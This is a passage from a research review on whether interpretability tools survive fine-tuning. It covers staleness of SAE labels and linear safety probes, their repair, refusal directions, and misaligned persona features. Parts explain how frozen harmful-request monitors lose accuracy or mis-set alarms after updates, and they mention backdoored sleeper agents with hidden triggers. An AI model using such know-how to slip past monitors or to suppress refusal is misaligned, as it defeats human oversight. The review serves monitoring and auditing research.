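Karvonen and colleagues score labels by giving a language model a latent's label and 14 unmarked texts, four that activate the latent and ten chosen at random, and asking it to predict which texts activate the latent. To test an old map this way, researchers would keep the SAE and its labels fixed and use the fine-tuned model's activations to determine which texts activate each latent. Reusing the original model's examples would not show whether the labels still apply, because the labels came from those examples.

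A judge that called every text inactive would be right on ten of the 14 texts, or 71%, so active and inactive texts should each count for half the score. Minder and colleagues made the task harder by choosing inactive texts on similar subjects to the active ones. That would help here because a slightly wrong label can pass a test against random texts. They also took active texts from the top, middle and bottom thirds of the latent's activation strengths, which would help because weak activations are the most likely to change.

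Measuring how fine-tuning affects the old labels requires scoring them on the original model too, since some may have been wrong from the start. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found incorrect automatic labels on some of the latents most useful for classifying text, in a model that had not been fine-tuned. Both models must also be scored on the same kind of text. Suppose the old labels score 80% on the original model with web pages, 74% on the original model with conversations, and 72% on the chat model with the same conversations. The change of text then accounts for six points of the drop and fine-tuning for two. Even those two points might reflect only the SAE's sensitivity to small disturbances, which could be tested by scoring the labels on the original model after random changes as large as those from fine-tuning.

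When an old label fails, researchers can write a new one from texts that activate the latent in the fine-tuned model, then score that too. If the new label scores well, the latent has acquired a different or wider meaning, and relabelling corrects the map. If no label scores well, the latent may now respond to a mixture of things, as it would if fine-tuning had placed a new feature between two old directions. A judge can check for this without a label by trying to spot the one inactive text in a group of active ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes this test, called intruder detection. Latents that are never active in the fine-tuned model need to be counted separately, because they have no active texts to use for scoring.

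Even a perfect label score would not reveal re-segmentation, so researchers would also have to compare the effects of removing each latent, as in Li's test.

The labelling test would need far fewer texts per latent to assess a whole dictionary than to assess a single latent. If labels are right about 80% of the time and the judgements are independent, 14 texts for each of 500 latents give an average with a standard error of about half a percentage point. For one latent, 14 texts give a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to detect most changes. Reducing that to 2 points for a latent that matters for safety would take around 400 texts in each model.

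## Do probes trained before an update still work after it?

A linear probe is easier to check than a feature label, because each of its predictions is either right or wrong. Researchers can train a probe on one version of a model, freeze it, and measure its staleness, meaning how much accuracy it loses on the next version. Developers have begun to use probes to detect harmful requests, so a stale probe can also be a safety problem.

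Two studies seem to disagree about how often probes become stale. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning often makes probes stale. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes trained on base models work about as well on models fine-tuned from them.

Both used AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 5 and 2, and two harmless ones score 3 and 1. The harmful request scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every positive example above every negative one gives 1.

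### The two results

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and what Duan calls refusal-compliance. The refusal-compliance probes separate unsafe prompts from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" These prompts came from XSTest, a public test set.

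Duan then updated the models in two main ways, quantization and fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely, so the model needs fewer computing resources to run. The fine-tuning used LoRA or QLoRA, which is LoRA applied to a quantized model. Six layers and five probes per layer brought the total to 2,520 combinations of model, property, update, layer and probe.

AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 1–3% of combinations after quantization, depending on the type of quantization, compared with 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA. About one in seven fine-tuned combinations ended with an AUC below 0.70. The table shows how much the properties differed, with all updates pooled.

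| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in detection rate at 1% false alarms | AUC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | 57.1% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | 21.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | 7.9% |

The last column understates the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the combinations involved quantization, which caused only about 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the figure must be at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

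But there were fewer than 2,520 independent tests, because Duan evaluated each LoRA adapter twice, once as a separate addition and once merged into the model's weights, with almost identical results. The main fine-tuning figures therefore come from only eight adapters, four for each model.

Tsatsos trained and tested the probes on XSTest, holding out whole types of prompt for the tests. Each of four base models had two successors, the chat model from its own developer and a distilled reasoning model from DeepSeek. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the distilled models on 800,000 samples prepared with its own reasoning model. Tsatsos also measured how far fine-tuning had rotated the safety direction, which is the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones.

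| Base model | AUC on base model | Rotation, distilled | Change in AUC, distilled | Rotation, chat | Change in AUC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. The experiments were small, with 450 XSTest prompts in total, and don't rule out a real loss of about 0.045 for one of the distilled models. Still, these changes don't resemble the losses Duan found for personal information.

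### How a direction can rotate without a loss of accuracy

A rotation of 35 degrees sounds as if it should ruin a fixed probe. To see why it needn't, suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves with the same spread. Let d be the distance between their averages divided by that spread. Then:

AUC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Now suppose the activations of the two classes form round clouds, and the probe points at an angle θ to the line between their centres. The probe registers only part of the distance between the centres, while the spread is the same in every direction:

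d for the frozen probe = d for the best new probe × cos θ

A frozen probe keeps 87% of the separation after a 30-degree rotation and 82% after a 35-degree rotation. In the distilled Llama model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to a separation (d) of 2.09. Keeping 82% of that gives a d of 1.71, or an AUC of 0.886, so the full effect of a 35-degree rotation would lower AUC by only about 0.04. The frozen probe's measured AUC was 0.897.

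This loss is also measured against the best probe for the new model, so the old probe may be no less accurate than before. Suppose the mean difference between unsafe and safe prompts is (2,0) in the base model and (2,1.15) in its successor, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The direction has turned by 30 degrees, but the difference along the first coordinate is still 2, so a probe that uses only that coordinate still has an AUC of 0.92. A new probe could use both coordinates and reach 0.95. Tsatsos's results fit this pattern. In all eight cases, probes trained on the successors scored higher than the original probes had on the base models.

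On the distilled models, the frozen probes kept between 88% and 98% of the available separation, more than the 82–86% predicted from the angles. The difference could be because real clouds aren't round. If the spread on the second coordinate in the example were 3 instead of 1, that coordinate would hardly help a new probe, and the old one would keep 98% of the separation despite the same rotation. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies in directions perpendicular to the probe's weights, where movement can't affect its score. The evidence for this is thin, because the estimates are uncertain and the probes on the chat models kept more separation than predicted in two cases and less in the other two.

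Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of them from labels such as whether a prompt began with "How", and they rotated about as much as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in all four families.

The formula also explains a little of the difference between Duan's properties, because a given loss of separation lowers AUC less when AUC starts near 1. A 35-degree rotation would lower an AUC of 0.993 by about 0.015 and an AUC of 0.848 by about 0.048, or three times as much. But the median fall for personal information was 17 times the fall for refusal-compliance, so most of the difference has another cause. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, which fine-tuning displaces more easily than a broad one like harmfulness. Also, one of the adapters was trained to remove personal information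 from text.

### Testing explanations for the conflict

The choice of property doesn't explain why Tsatsos's and Duan's headline results differ. The results do partly concern different properties, since Tsatsos's XSTest probes do the same job as Duan's refusal-compliance probes, which were the most stable of the four. But probes for this property also went stale in a third study. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's set-up with XSTest probes on two Qwen2.5 chat models, including the 7-billion-parameter one that Duan had used. Fine-tuning these models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals lowered average AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger model and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller one.

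Whether a probe still works after an update may depend on the layer. Duan averaged over six fixed layers, while Tsatsos chose layers that worked well in validation. But when Tsatsos applied a simpler probe at every layer, the largest loss was only 0.030.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes for harmful requests, partly on the dataset Duan used for that property, and tested them on 16 public model updates. At the layers selected in validation, AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. Only two of the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer met Duan's criteria for a stale probe, so layer choice seems to explain little.

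These results also make prompt format and LoRA less likely explanations. Duan formatted prompts as chat messages while Tsatsos used plain text, but Shire and Kim used chat formatting for many of their updates and still found stable AUCs. They also made nine LoRA versions of a Mistral model, and none was stale on average over its five probes at the selected layer, so LoRA alone isn't enough to cause staleness.

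Heavier training doesn't predict greater damage. DeepSeek's distillation was far more extensive than any of the LoRA training, yet Tsatsos's probes still worked after it. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral on a safety dataset, the average activation on harmless prompts had moved at least twice as far after 25 steps as after 100 or 400. Later training may undo part of the early shift, but that is a guess. Tsatsos also tried models trained only by reinforcement learning, but their activations were too similar to those of the base models (cosine similarities of 0.9998 or more) to show whether a probe can survive a real change.

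The most likely remaining explanation is that the studies probed different token positions. Duan trained probes on the activation at the prompt's final token. Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged over the whole prompt or the user's message. In a chat-formatted prompt, the final token is usually part of the markers around the messages, where Minder and colleagues found many of their chat-only latents. Fine-tuning may change activations there more than elsewhere, and averaging over many tokens would make that change smaller.

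Duan also tested probes on the models' responses in 12 combinations, and these lost more AUC than the prompt probes (0.082 compared with 0.030). The problem therefore isn't limited to the last token of the prompt, but these results don't show whether averaging over the prompt would prevent it. To test that directly, researchers could train last-token and prompt-averaged probes on the same prompts and apply them to the same fine-tuned model.

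### A stable ranking with a broken alarm

A probe can fail seriously after an update even if its AUC doesn't change. To use the probe as an alarm, a developer has to choose a threshold, and AUC doesn't depend on that threshold.

Suppose the scores of harmless prompts average 0, those of harmful prompts average 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts and detects 75% of harmful ones. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, false alarms rise to 15%. If it subtracts 1 from every score, false alarms almost disappear, but the detection rate falls to 37%. The AUC is 0.983 in all three cases because shifting every score equally doesn't change how the prompts rank.

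Shire and Kim found real examples of both failures. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate and kept them fixed after each update. When the base model Mistral-7B v0.1 became a chat model, false alarms rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUC fell by only 0.0058. For probes trained on that chat model, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5% on the model's next version, while AUC fell by only 0.004. In 11 of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled or fell by at least half, yet none of the 18 probes would count as stale under Duan's criteria. Most of the failures involved base models becoming chat models, but those comparisons also used a different text format from the rest, so the type of update may not be the cause.

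Tsatsos's probes show a similar problem at their default threshold, which was not set for a particular false-alarm rate. They falsely flagged 29–42% of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign on the base models, and 38–68% on the distilled models.

Even a new threshold may not restore a probe's performance. Duan chose a new threshold on each updated model for the detection rates in the table of properties above. At 1% false alarms, probes for harmful requests still lost a median of 10 percentage points of detection, although their AUC fell by only 0.024. AUC counts every pair of examples equally, while a threshold at 1% depends only on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. This also makes the detection rates imprecise, because a test set contained at most about 150 negative examples and one or two of them could determine the threshold.

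### Repairing a stale probe

When only the threshold has failed, developers can easily fix it by running a saved set of harmless prompts through the updated model and choosing a new threshold that 1% of them exceed. This brought false alarms back to within about 2% of the target rate in all nine cases where Shire and Kim tried it on base-model updates. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) describes a similar practice for security classifiers. After each retraining, developers use harmless samples to convert the new raw scores into false-alarm rates, so a threshold on the converted scores still corresponds to the same false-alarm rate.

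Resetting the threshold can't repair a ranking that has become worse, but developers can train a new probe on the updated model. In 42 combinations that Duan checked, new probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen ones had lost. Training them requires labelled examples again, so Duan also tried a repair called realignment, which needs no labels.

Realignment starts by running the same ordinary prompts through both versions of the model, which gives pairs of old and new activations. Researchers then fit a matrix A that translates the new activations into the old ones. One common method chooses A to minimise:

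Σ ‖A xᵢ,new − xᵢ,old‖²

They then apply the unchanged probe to A x_new. In the earlier example of a French newspaper story, rotating the direction for French by 30 degrees changed the activation from (3,1) to about (2.60, 2.50). Fitting A requires only pairs of activations, not labels for which texts are in French. With enough pairs, A would divide the first coordinate by 0.87 to get the strength of French, then subtract half of that strength from the second coordinate. This turns (2.60, 2.50) back into (3,1), and the old probe works again.

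Duan tried this on 216 combinations, of which 105 needed no repair. Realignment repaired the other 111 by a lenient criterion, which required recovering half of the lost AUC or raising AUC above 0.70. The actual recoveries were much better. For personal information, realignment restored AUC to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before fine-tuning. Matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes much worse, so the correct pairing matters.

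Realignment does not always work this well. Shire and Kim mention a concurrent study in which it closed much of the gap after several stages of training but sometimes made the probe worse. In their own tests, it preserved AUC but often not the false-alarm rate. With a matrix fitted by ridge regression, that rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a matrix restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of the 27. Ridge regression pulls its predictions towards the average, which may matter here because the threshold depends on extreme scores. A realigned probe therefore needs its threshold reset as well.

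Bakker and Louizos instead designed probes that depend less on a model's coordinates. They chose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and described each activation x by its angles to the anchors' activations:

r(x) = [angle(x, a₁), angle(x, a₂), …, angle(x, aₖ)]

This is a relative representation. If an update rotated the whole activation space, every coordinate would change but the angles would stay the same, as long as the anchors' activations also came from the updated model. The number of angles doesn't depend on the size of the model, so a probe trained on them can even transfer between unrelated models. Bakker and Louizos also used a global version, which joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before computing the angles.

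After the refusal training that made ordinary probes stale, the global probes lost at most 0.012 AUC on the larger Qwen model and 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller one. Much of the benefit probably comes from combining layers, since single-layer versions on the larger model did worse than ordinary probes in all but one of the quantization and fine-tuning settings. The geometry of rotation doesn't seem to be the reason. The probes used the anchors' activations from the old model, and recomputing those activations with the updated model often made the losses larger. An ordinary probe trained on the same six layers together would show how much the angles add.

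Moving probes between unrelated models is harder. In safety tests, the best transferred probes kept about 85% of the above-chance AUC of probes trained on the target model. A probe meant to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.524, close to guessing, when transferred to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS scored 0.787, so the model did contain the information, but the transferred probe could not detect it.

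### What a successful repair implies

When a retrained probe works, the updated model's activations must still contain enough information to detect the property. But the new probe may rely on different evidence, because it was trained on the labels again. Realignment is stronger evidence of continuity when it works, because it leaves the probe's weights unchanged and uses no labels. The old activations, including the part the probe needs, must then be largely recoverable from the new ones. Duan therefore concludes that fine-tuning usually moved the information without erasing it.

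A repaired probe can work even if the original feature didn't survive as a unit. In a model with 2,000 dimensions, the matrix A contains 4 million numbers, and it can reconstruct an old feature from anything that correlates with that feature. Suppose the original model had a feature for phone numbers, and the fine-tuned model has only separate features for digits and contact details. A might combine these well enough for the old probe to work. The repair also gives no evidence that the model still uses the information.

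A probe can also keep working after an update because it relies partly on the prompt's wording, which the update can't change. Tsatsos tested this with a classifier that received only short sequences of characters from the text. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes' 0.878 to 0.931, but on OR-Bench it scored 0.640, only slightly below the Llama probe's 0.669. The Llama probe's success on the successor models is therefore weaker evidence that a harmfulness feature survived.

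Even with these qualifications, the results support a good deal of the reuse view. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and dimensions but come from separate training runs, and when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary trivia probes between them, the probes did no better than chance. Tsatsos's probes, however, moved from base models to their successors with almost no loss, so fine-tuning must have preserved much of the original coordinate system. These probes can't show whether fine-tuning also added new features, because each one detects a property that researchers chose before the update.

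## What safety training does to the features behind refusal and misconduct

Base models seldom refuse requests but chat models often do, so refusal is a good place to look for new features. Fine-tuning on bad examples can also make a model misbehave in ways its developers never intended. In both cases, training could have built new features or made use of ones the model already had.

### The refusal direction

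Arditi, Obeso and colleagues gave researchers a simple way to study refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They recorded a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. According to Galichin and colleagues, changing a chat model's activations along this one direction changes whether the model refuses, and adding r makes it refuse even harmless requests.

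The subtraction picks up everything that differs between the two sets of requests, so r may combine several features. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites studies in which models represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it, and others that found several independent directions behind refusal. Minder and colleagues also found several refusal latents with different triggers.

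This makes it hard to compare refusal directions between models. If safety training makes an existing apology feature also activate on harmful requests, the refusal direction r turns towards that feature even though no feature has changed direction. A large angle between two models' refusal directions can therefore result from feature drift alone.

### What base models already have

Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 100 harmful requests to the base model Llama-3.1-8B, and 21% of its answers began with a phrase such as "I can't". Meta's chat version refused 98%. Galichin and colleagues' claim that refusal is absent from base models is therefore too strong, at least for this model.

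Du, Li and colleagues then calculated refusal directions for the base model, the chat version and a third model. The Tülu 3 project made the third model from the same base model using only supervised fine-tuning. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. They also added each direction to the models' activations on harmless requests. The table shows how many of these requests the models then refused.

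| Direction added | Base model | Supervised model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| From the base model | 59% | 85% | 8% |
| From the supervised model | not reported | 100% | 98% |
| From the chat model | not reported | not reported | 100% |

Du, Li and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction has limited use afterwards. The results for the chat model fit that conclusion well. The results for the supervised model are less clear, because the base model's direction made it refuse 85% of harmless requests but hardly affected its refusals of harmful ones.

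The 98% figure is the most interesting, because two groups fine-tuned the same base model separately, yet the direction from one model worked almost perfectly in the other. This would probably not happen if each group's training had built a refusal feature from nothing, so the base model probably supplied something that both used. It may have been something simple, such as existing features for beginning a sentence with an apology.

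There is also evidence in the opposite direction. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), cited by Du, Li and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also works in its base model, so the base model's later layers must already respond to it. Unlike with backtracking, evidence is missing on whether the base model ever produces the direction on ordinary text.

### Why refusal changes more than truthfulness

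The low similarity probably doesn't come from a rotation of the whole activation space, because that would also have changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Du, Li and colleagues calculated that direction too, and it was very similar in all three models. On six sets of statements, probes trained on the base model were within 4 percentage points of the accuracy of probes trained on the fine-tuned models themselves, and were often slightly better.

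In their experiments on factual knowledge, they took an activation from one model as it processed a true statement and inserted it into another model that was processing a false one, to see whether the second model would now judge the statement true. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the fine-tuned models, but activations from the fine-tuned models often failed in the base model. Fine-tuning had evidently kept the old representations of facts usable while adding some that the base model could not use. This is better evidence for added features than a low cosine similarity, because the experiment tested whether the base model's later layers could use the fine-tuned models' activations.

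The comparison between truthfulness and refusal has a weakness. For refusal, Du, Li and colleagues searched each model for the layer and token position where the direction had the most effect. If the chosen layer or position differed between models, that alone would lower the cosine similarity.

The choice of position may also explain an apparent conflict with Tsatsos, whose safety direction turned by only 24 degrees between Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. Tsatsos averaged over the end of prompts without chat formatting, whereas a search for the greatest effect on refusal probably favours positions where the model is about to answer. The base model's representation of harmfulness may therefore change little, while the features that turn it into a refusal change much more. The two studies also used different prompts, so this is a guess until someone measures both positions on the same prompts.

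### How much of the direction an old dictionary contains

Galichin and colleagues tested more directly whether refusal uses features from before fine-tuning. They used an SAE trained on a middle layer of the base version of Gemma 2 2B and calculated the refusal direction in the chat version. They measured how much more active each latent was on harmful requests than on harmless ones, once with the chat model's activations and once with the base model's, and picked the top latents each time. Then they looked for the combination of those latents' directions, using no negative weights, that came closest to the refusal direction.

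The square of the cosine similarity gives the share of the direction's squared length that the combination accounts for.

| Latents used | Cosine, picked from chat model | Share | Cosine, picked from base model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.30 | 9% | 0.12 | 1% |
| 32 | 0.44 | 19% | 0.31 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.51 | 26% | 0.34 | 12% |

These figures are well above chance. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, so 64 random directions would explain less than 3% of the refusal direction's squared length on average. The base model's dictionary therefore contains part of what the chat model uses to refuse. But even the best combination is 59 degrees from the refusal direction and leaves about three quarters of its squared length unexplained.

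Some of the missing part may lie in other old latents. Galichin and colleagues stopped at 64 of the 65,536 latents, but the share was still rising and had grown by 7 percentage points between 32 and 64. Another part may be in the base model but missing from the dictionary. The SAE was trained on ordinary pretraining text, and Galichin and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which SAEs trained on a base model with chat-focused data could approximate refusal directions. The rest could be a new feature.

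A simple calculation would narrow this down. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of latent directions plus a fixed offset, and the offset cancels when one average is subtracted from another. The dictionary's complete account of the refusal direction is therefore:

r̂ = Σ (mean strength of latent i on harmful requests − its mean strength on harmless requests) × dᵢ

The difference between r and r̂ is the part of r that the dictionary misses. Researchers could calculate the same difference for the base model's own direction. If it were much larger in the chat model, that would be evidence of something new, or at least of a rotation out of the directions the dictionary covers.

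Only five latents were in both sets of 64. Galichin and colleagues take this as a sign that the chat model uses different existing features, as feature drift predicts. But they measured the chat model's activations at the last marker before its answer and the base model's at a line break after the plain request, so some latents may have differed because of the formatting. Running the base model on chat-formatted requests would separate the two causes.

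The better fit of the latents picked from the chat model is also less informative than it looks. They were picked by the chat model's average difference, which was also the target, so they were almost bound to fit better. Interventions give stronger evidence. Changing the chat model's activations along the direction rebuilt from these latents altered how often it refused, while the direction rebuilt from latents picked from the base model had much less effect. The old latents therefore play a causal part in refusal, which supports recruitment but can't rule out a new feature that works alongside them.

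Researchers have also trained SAEs on the differences between base and chat activations. Galichin and colleagues cite one such study that isolated latents responsible for refusal. But like a crosscoder, this method can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

### Different training methods, different refusals

If safety training recruits old features, different training methods might still recruit different ones. Nguyen and colleagues compared three methods on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B, starting each time from the base model:

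- supervised fine-tuning on written answers;
- supervised fine-tuning on answers that begin by reasoning about whether the request is harmful;
- preference-based fine-tuning with a method called ORPO.

They then calculated a refusal direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. In all three model families, each training method produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were always closer to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning-based training. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine similarity between the supervised fine-tuning and ORPO directions fell from 0.80 to 0.72, meaning the angle between them grew from 37 to 44 degrees.

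Nguyen and colleagues also measured the length of each refusal direction relative to the average activation at that layer. In Llama, this relative length peaked between layers 22 and 27 after plain supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, then declined. After reasoning-based training, it rose gradually through the network without a sharp peak. The component with the greatest influence on refusal in Llama was an attention head after plain supervised fine-tuning, but an MLP (a layer's other main component, which processes each token separately) after reasoning-based training. ORPO spread the influence over several MLPs.

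Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, and not just the data, determines how a model computes refusal. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts, although they describe the data as matched. The other two methods shared 20,000 prompts, of which 16,000 were ordinary instructions. The comparison between those two is therefore cleaner, and it is also the one in which the refusal directions consistently differed.

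Even there, the difference may partly reflect when the models decide whether to refuse. A model trained to reason first can postpone that decision until it has written its reasoning, so activations recorded at the end of the prompt may capture its recognition of harm but little of its decision to refuse. Recording activations again at the end of the reasoning would test this. Nguyen and colleagues also turned on Qwen's reasoning mode for only one of the three methods, which changes the format of the text.

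The models also behaved differently. On 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming, the Gemma model refused 36.0% after plain supervised fine-tuning, 31.6% after ORPO and 0.8% after reasoning-based training. Some of the internal differences could therefore reflect different policies about what to refuse, rather than different ways of carrying out the same policy.

Random variation could also have caused the gap between methods in Gemma. When Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the refusal directions from resampled prompts, the cosine similarities stayed above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of the fine-tuned Qwen models, where they were 0.7–0.8. The choice of prompts therefore can't explain the gap in Gemma. But they trained each model only once per method. Two runs of the same method with different seeds might also produce different refusal directions, so it is hard to know how much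 of the gap the method caused.

This result gives anyone who maintains an interpretability map a reason not to treat all chat versions of a base model as the same. A description of refusal made for one fine-tuned model may be wrong for another with the same base model.

### Does safety training affect earlier layers more?

Of the four tasks Chopra studied, only refusing harmful requests had more disrupted latents at layer 7 (30) than at layer 22 (10). The counts at layers 7 and 22 were 10 and 20 for school maths, 10 and 10 for logical inference, and 10 and 50 for tool calls. Chopra suggests that safety training shapes a model differently from other training, and at an earlier layer.

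The counts are weak evidence for this. Chopra found the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations, flagged those that switched unusually many latents on or off, and then listed the ten latents that each flagged direction switched most often. All the counts are therefore multiples of ten, and "30 against 10" means three flagged directions against one. A single direction accounted for 89% of the variance in the change at layer 7, so the other two accounted for at most 11% between them.

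Chopra's direct measurements don't show safety training to be unusual in this way. The similarity between latents before and after training was almost the same for safety as for school maths, both at layer 7 (0.898 for safety and 0.894 for maths) and at layer 22 (0.707 and 0.708). Both kinds of training changed the later layer more. The experiment could not show where refusal first develops because the starting model was already a chat model.

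### Switching off bad behaviour without removing it

Safety training is also meant to make some behaviours less likely, but the features behind them may remain. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues studied how preference training reduces toxic language. According to a summary by Du, Li and colleagues, the model kept the vectors that promote toxic text but learned small offsets, spread across the network, that bypass them.

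For example, suppose a neuron writes a toxic direction into the residual stream whenever its input exceeds 1, and on some prompt the input is 1.2. After training, 20 earlier components each lower that input by 0.02. The input is now 0.8, so the neuron stays inactive even though its weights haven't changed. None of the 20 components would look like a safety feature if researchers studied it alone.

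An old map would still describe the neuron correctly, but it would not show that the neuron had stopped being active on such prompts. A crosscoder could easily have the opposite problem and classify the toxic feature as base-only. The base-only latents that Lindsey and colleagues found for assistants behaving badly may have disappeared from the fine-tuned model, or they may only have become inactive on the text the researchers used. The difference matters for safety because later training could reactivate an inactive feature. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that a little retraining restored the plot twists that fine-tuning had suppressed.

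### Persona features and persona vectors

Training a model on narrow bad examples, such as incorrect medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model already has features for personas, or kinds of character, because its pretraining text contains many of them. Making a "bad character" feature more active is then an easy way to fit the new examples, but it also affects everything else the model writes.

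*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used a fixed dictionary from the base model and supports this explanation. Galichin and colleagues summarise its main result as finding that base models contain "misaligned persona" features, which become stronger when fine-tuning data contain harmful material.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which represents character traits as directions in activation space. Galichin and colleagues report that Chen's team fine-tuned models on datasets chosen for particular personality traits and found that persona vectors present before this fine-tuning mediated the resulting changes in behaviour. If the starting model was already a chat model, the result doesn't show whether the vectors came from pretraining or from its chat training.

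A fixed dictionary from the base model is good at showing that a feature existed before fine-tuning, but it would miss any new features. Finding that old persona features grew stronger therefore doesn't show that they were the only cause.

Crosscoders have a different weakness. They tend to make old features look new, so it is informative that Kassem and colleagues also found evidence of reuse with one. Their main direction from models trained on bad advice had a similar effect in the original models, but they did not show that the original models ever produce such a direction on ordinary text. The fixed dictionary provides that evidence, at least for the models Wang and colleagues studied. Nobody has shown that the two studies found the same feature, but together they make a stronger case for reuse than the evidence on refusal does.

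The case is weaker for misconduct that has no close counterpart in pretraining. Bricken and colleagues studied sleeper agents trained to produce one particular hateful phrase in response to a deployment tag. A base model may well have features for hatred and for software deployment, but there is no reason to expect a connection between them. Fine-tuning must have built that connection, and perhaps a feature to represent it.

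Galichin and colleagues propose monitoring drift in existing features as an early warning that fine-tuning is going wrong. This is sensible for emergent misalignment, because the relevant features seem to exist before fine-tuning, so researchers can choose them in advance. To find a hidden trigger, an auditor would also need a dictionary trained on the fine-tuned model or on both models together.

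## How learning categories changes the parts people see

Psychologists were asking whether learning creates new features or changes the use of old ones long before researchers asked the same about language models. In 1955, James and Eleanor Gibson published a paper whose title asked whether perceptual learning is differentiation or enrichment. Differentiation means that people come to notice more of what their senses already provide, and enrichment means that they add something to it.

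Perceptual learning, a lasting change in perception through experience, can happen without feedback. In a 1956 experiment, rats that had seen circles and triangles, without having to respond to them, later learned to tell the two apart much more easily than rats that had not seen them. Learning categories gives the learner another reason to notice some parts of an object and ignore others. If every member of one category has a hooked tail and no member of the other does, the tail is a diagnostic part, meaning that the learner can use it to identify an object's category.

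### Four mechanisms

In his 1998 review *Perceptual Learning*, the psychologist Robert Goldstone distinguished four mechanisms. One is attentional weighting, in which people rely more on useful features and less on others. In a classic example from 1949, Lawrence rewarded rats for choosing correctly between rough and smooth surfaces, then gave them a new task in which texture indicated whether to respond left or right. They learned it faster than rats that had first learned to tell black from white. But Schyns, Goldstone and Thibaut (1998), in *The development of features in object concepts*, point out that the rats may have learned only that texture is useful, without coming to see the surfaces differently.

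In stimulus imprinting, a person develops a detector for something they have seen often, either a whole object or part of one. For example, someone who passes the same shop sign every day might come to recognise its outline at once without working through its letters.

Differentiation separates properties that a person used to perceive together. Adults can easily judge a square's size while ignoring its brightness, but they find it hard to judge a colour's brightness while ignoring its saturation (how vivid it is). With training, they can learn to separate brightness from saturation. Young children seem to have the same difficulty separating size from brightness.

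Unitization does the reverse and joins several parts into one unit. A novice may see a chessboard as a random collection of pieces where an expert sees an ordered arrangement. After long practice at searching for one shape among others, people also seem to start treating a combination of lines as a single feature, which makes their searches faster.

Attentional weighting changes only how much each existing feature counts. The other three mechanisms change the set of features, which is much harder to show.

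### Sharper discrimination along relevant dimensions

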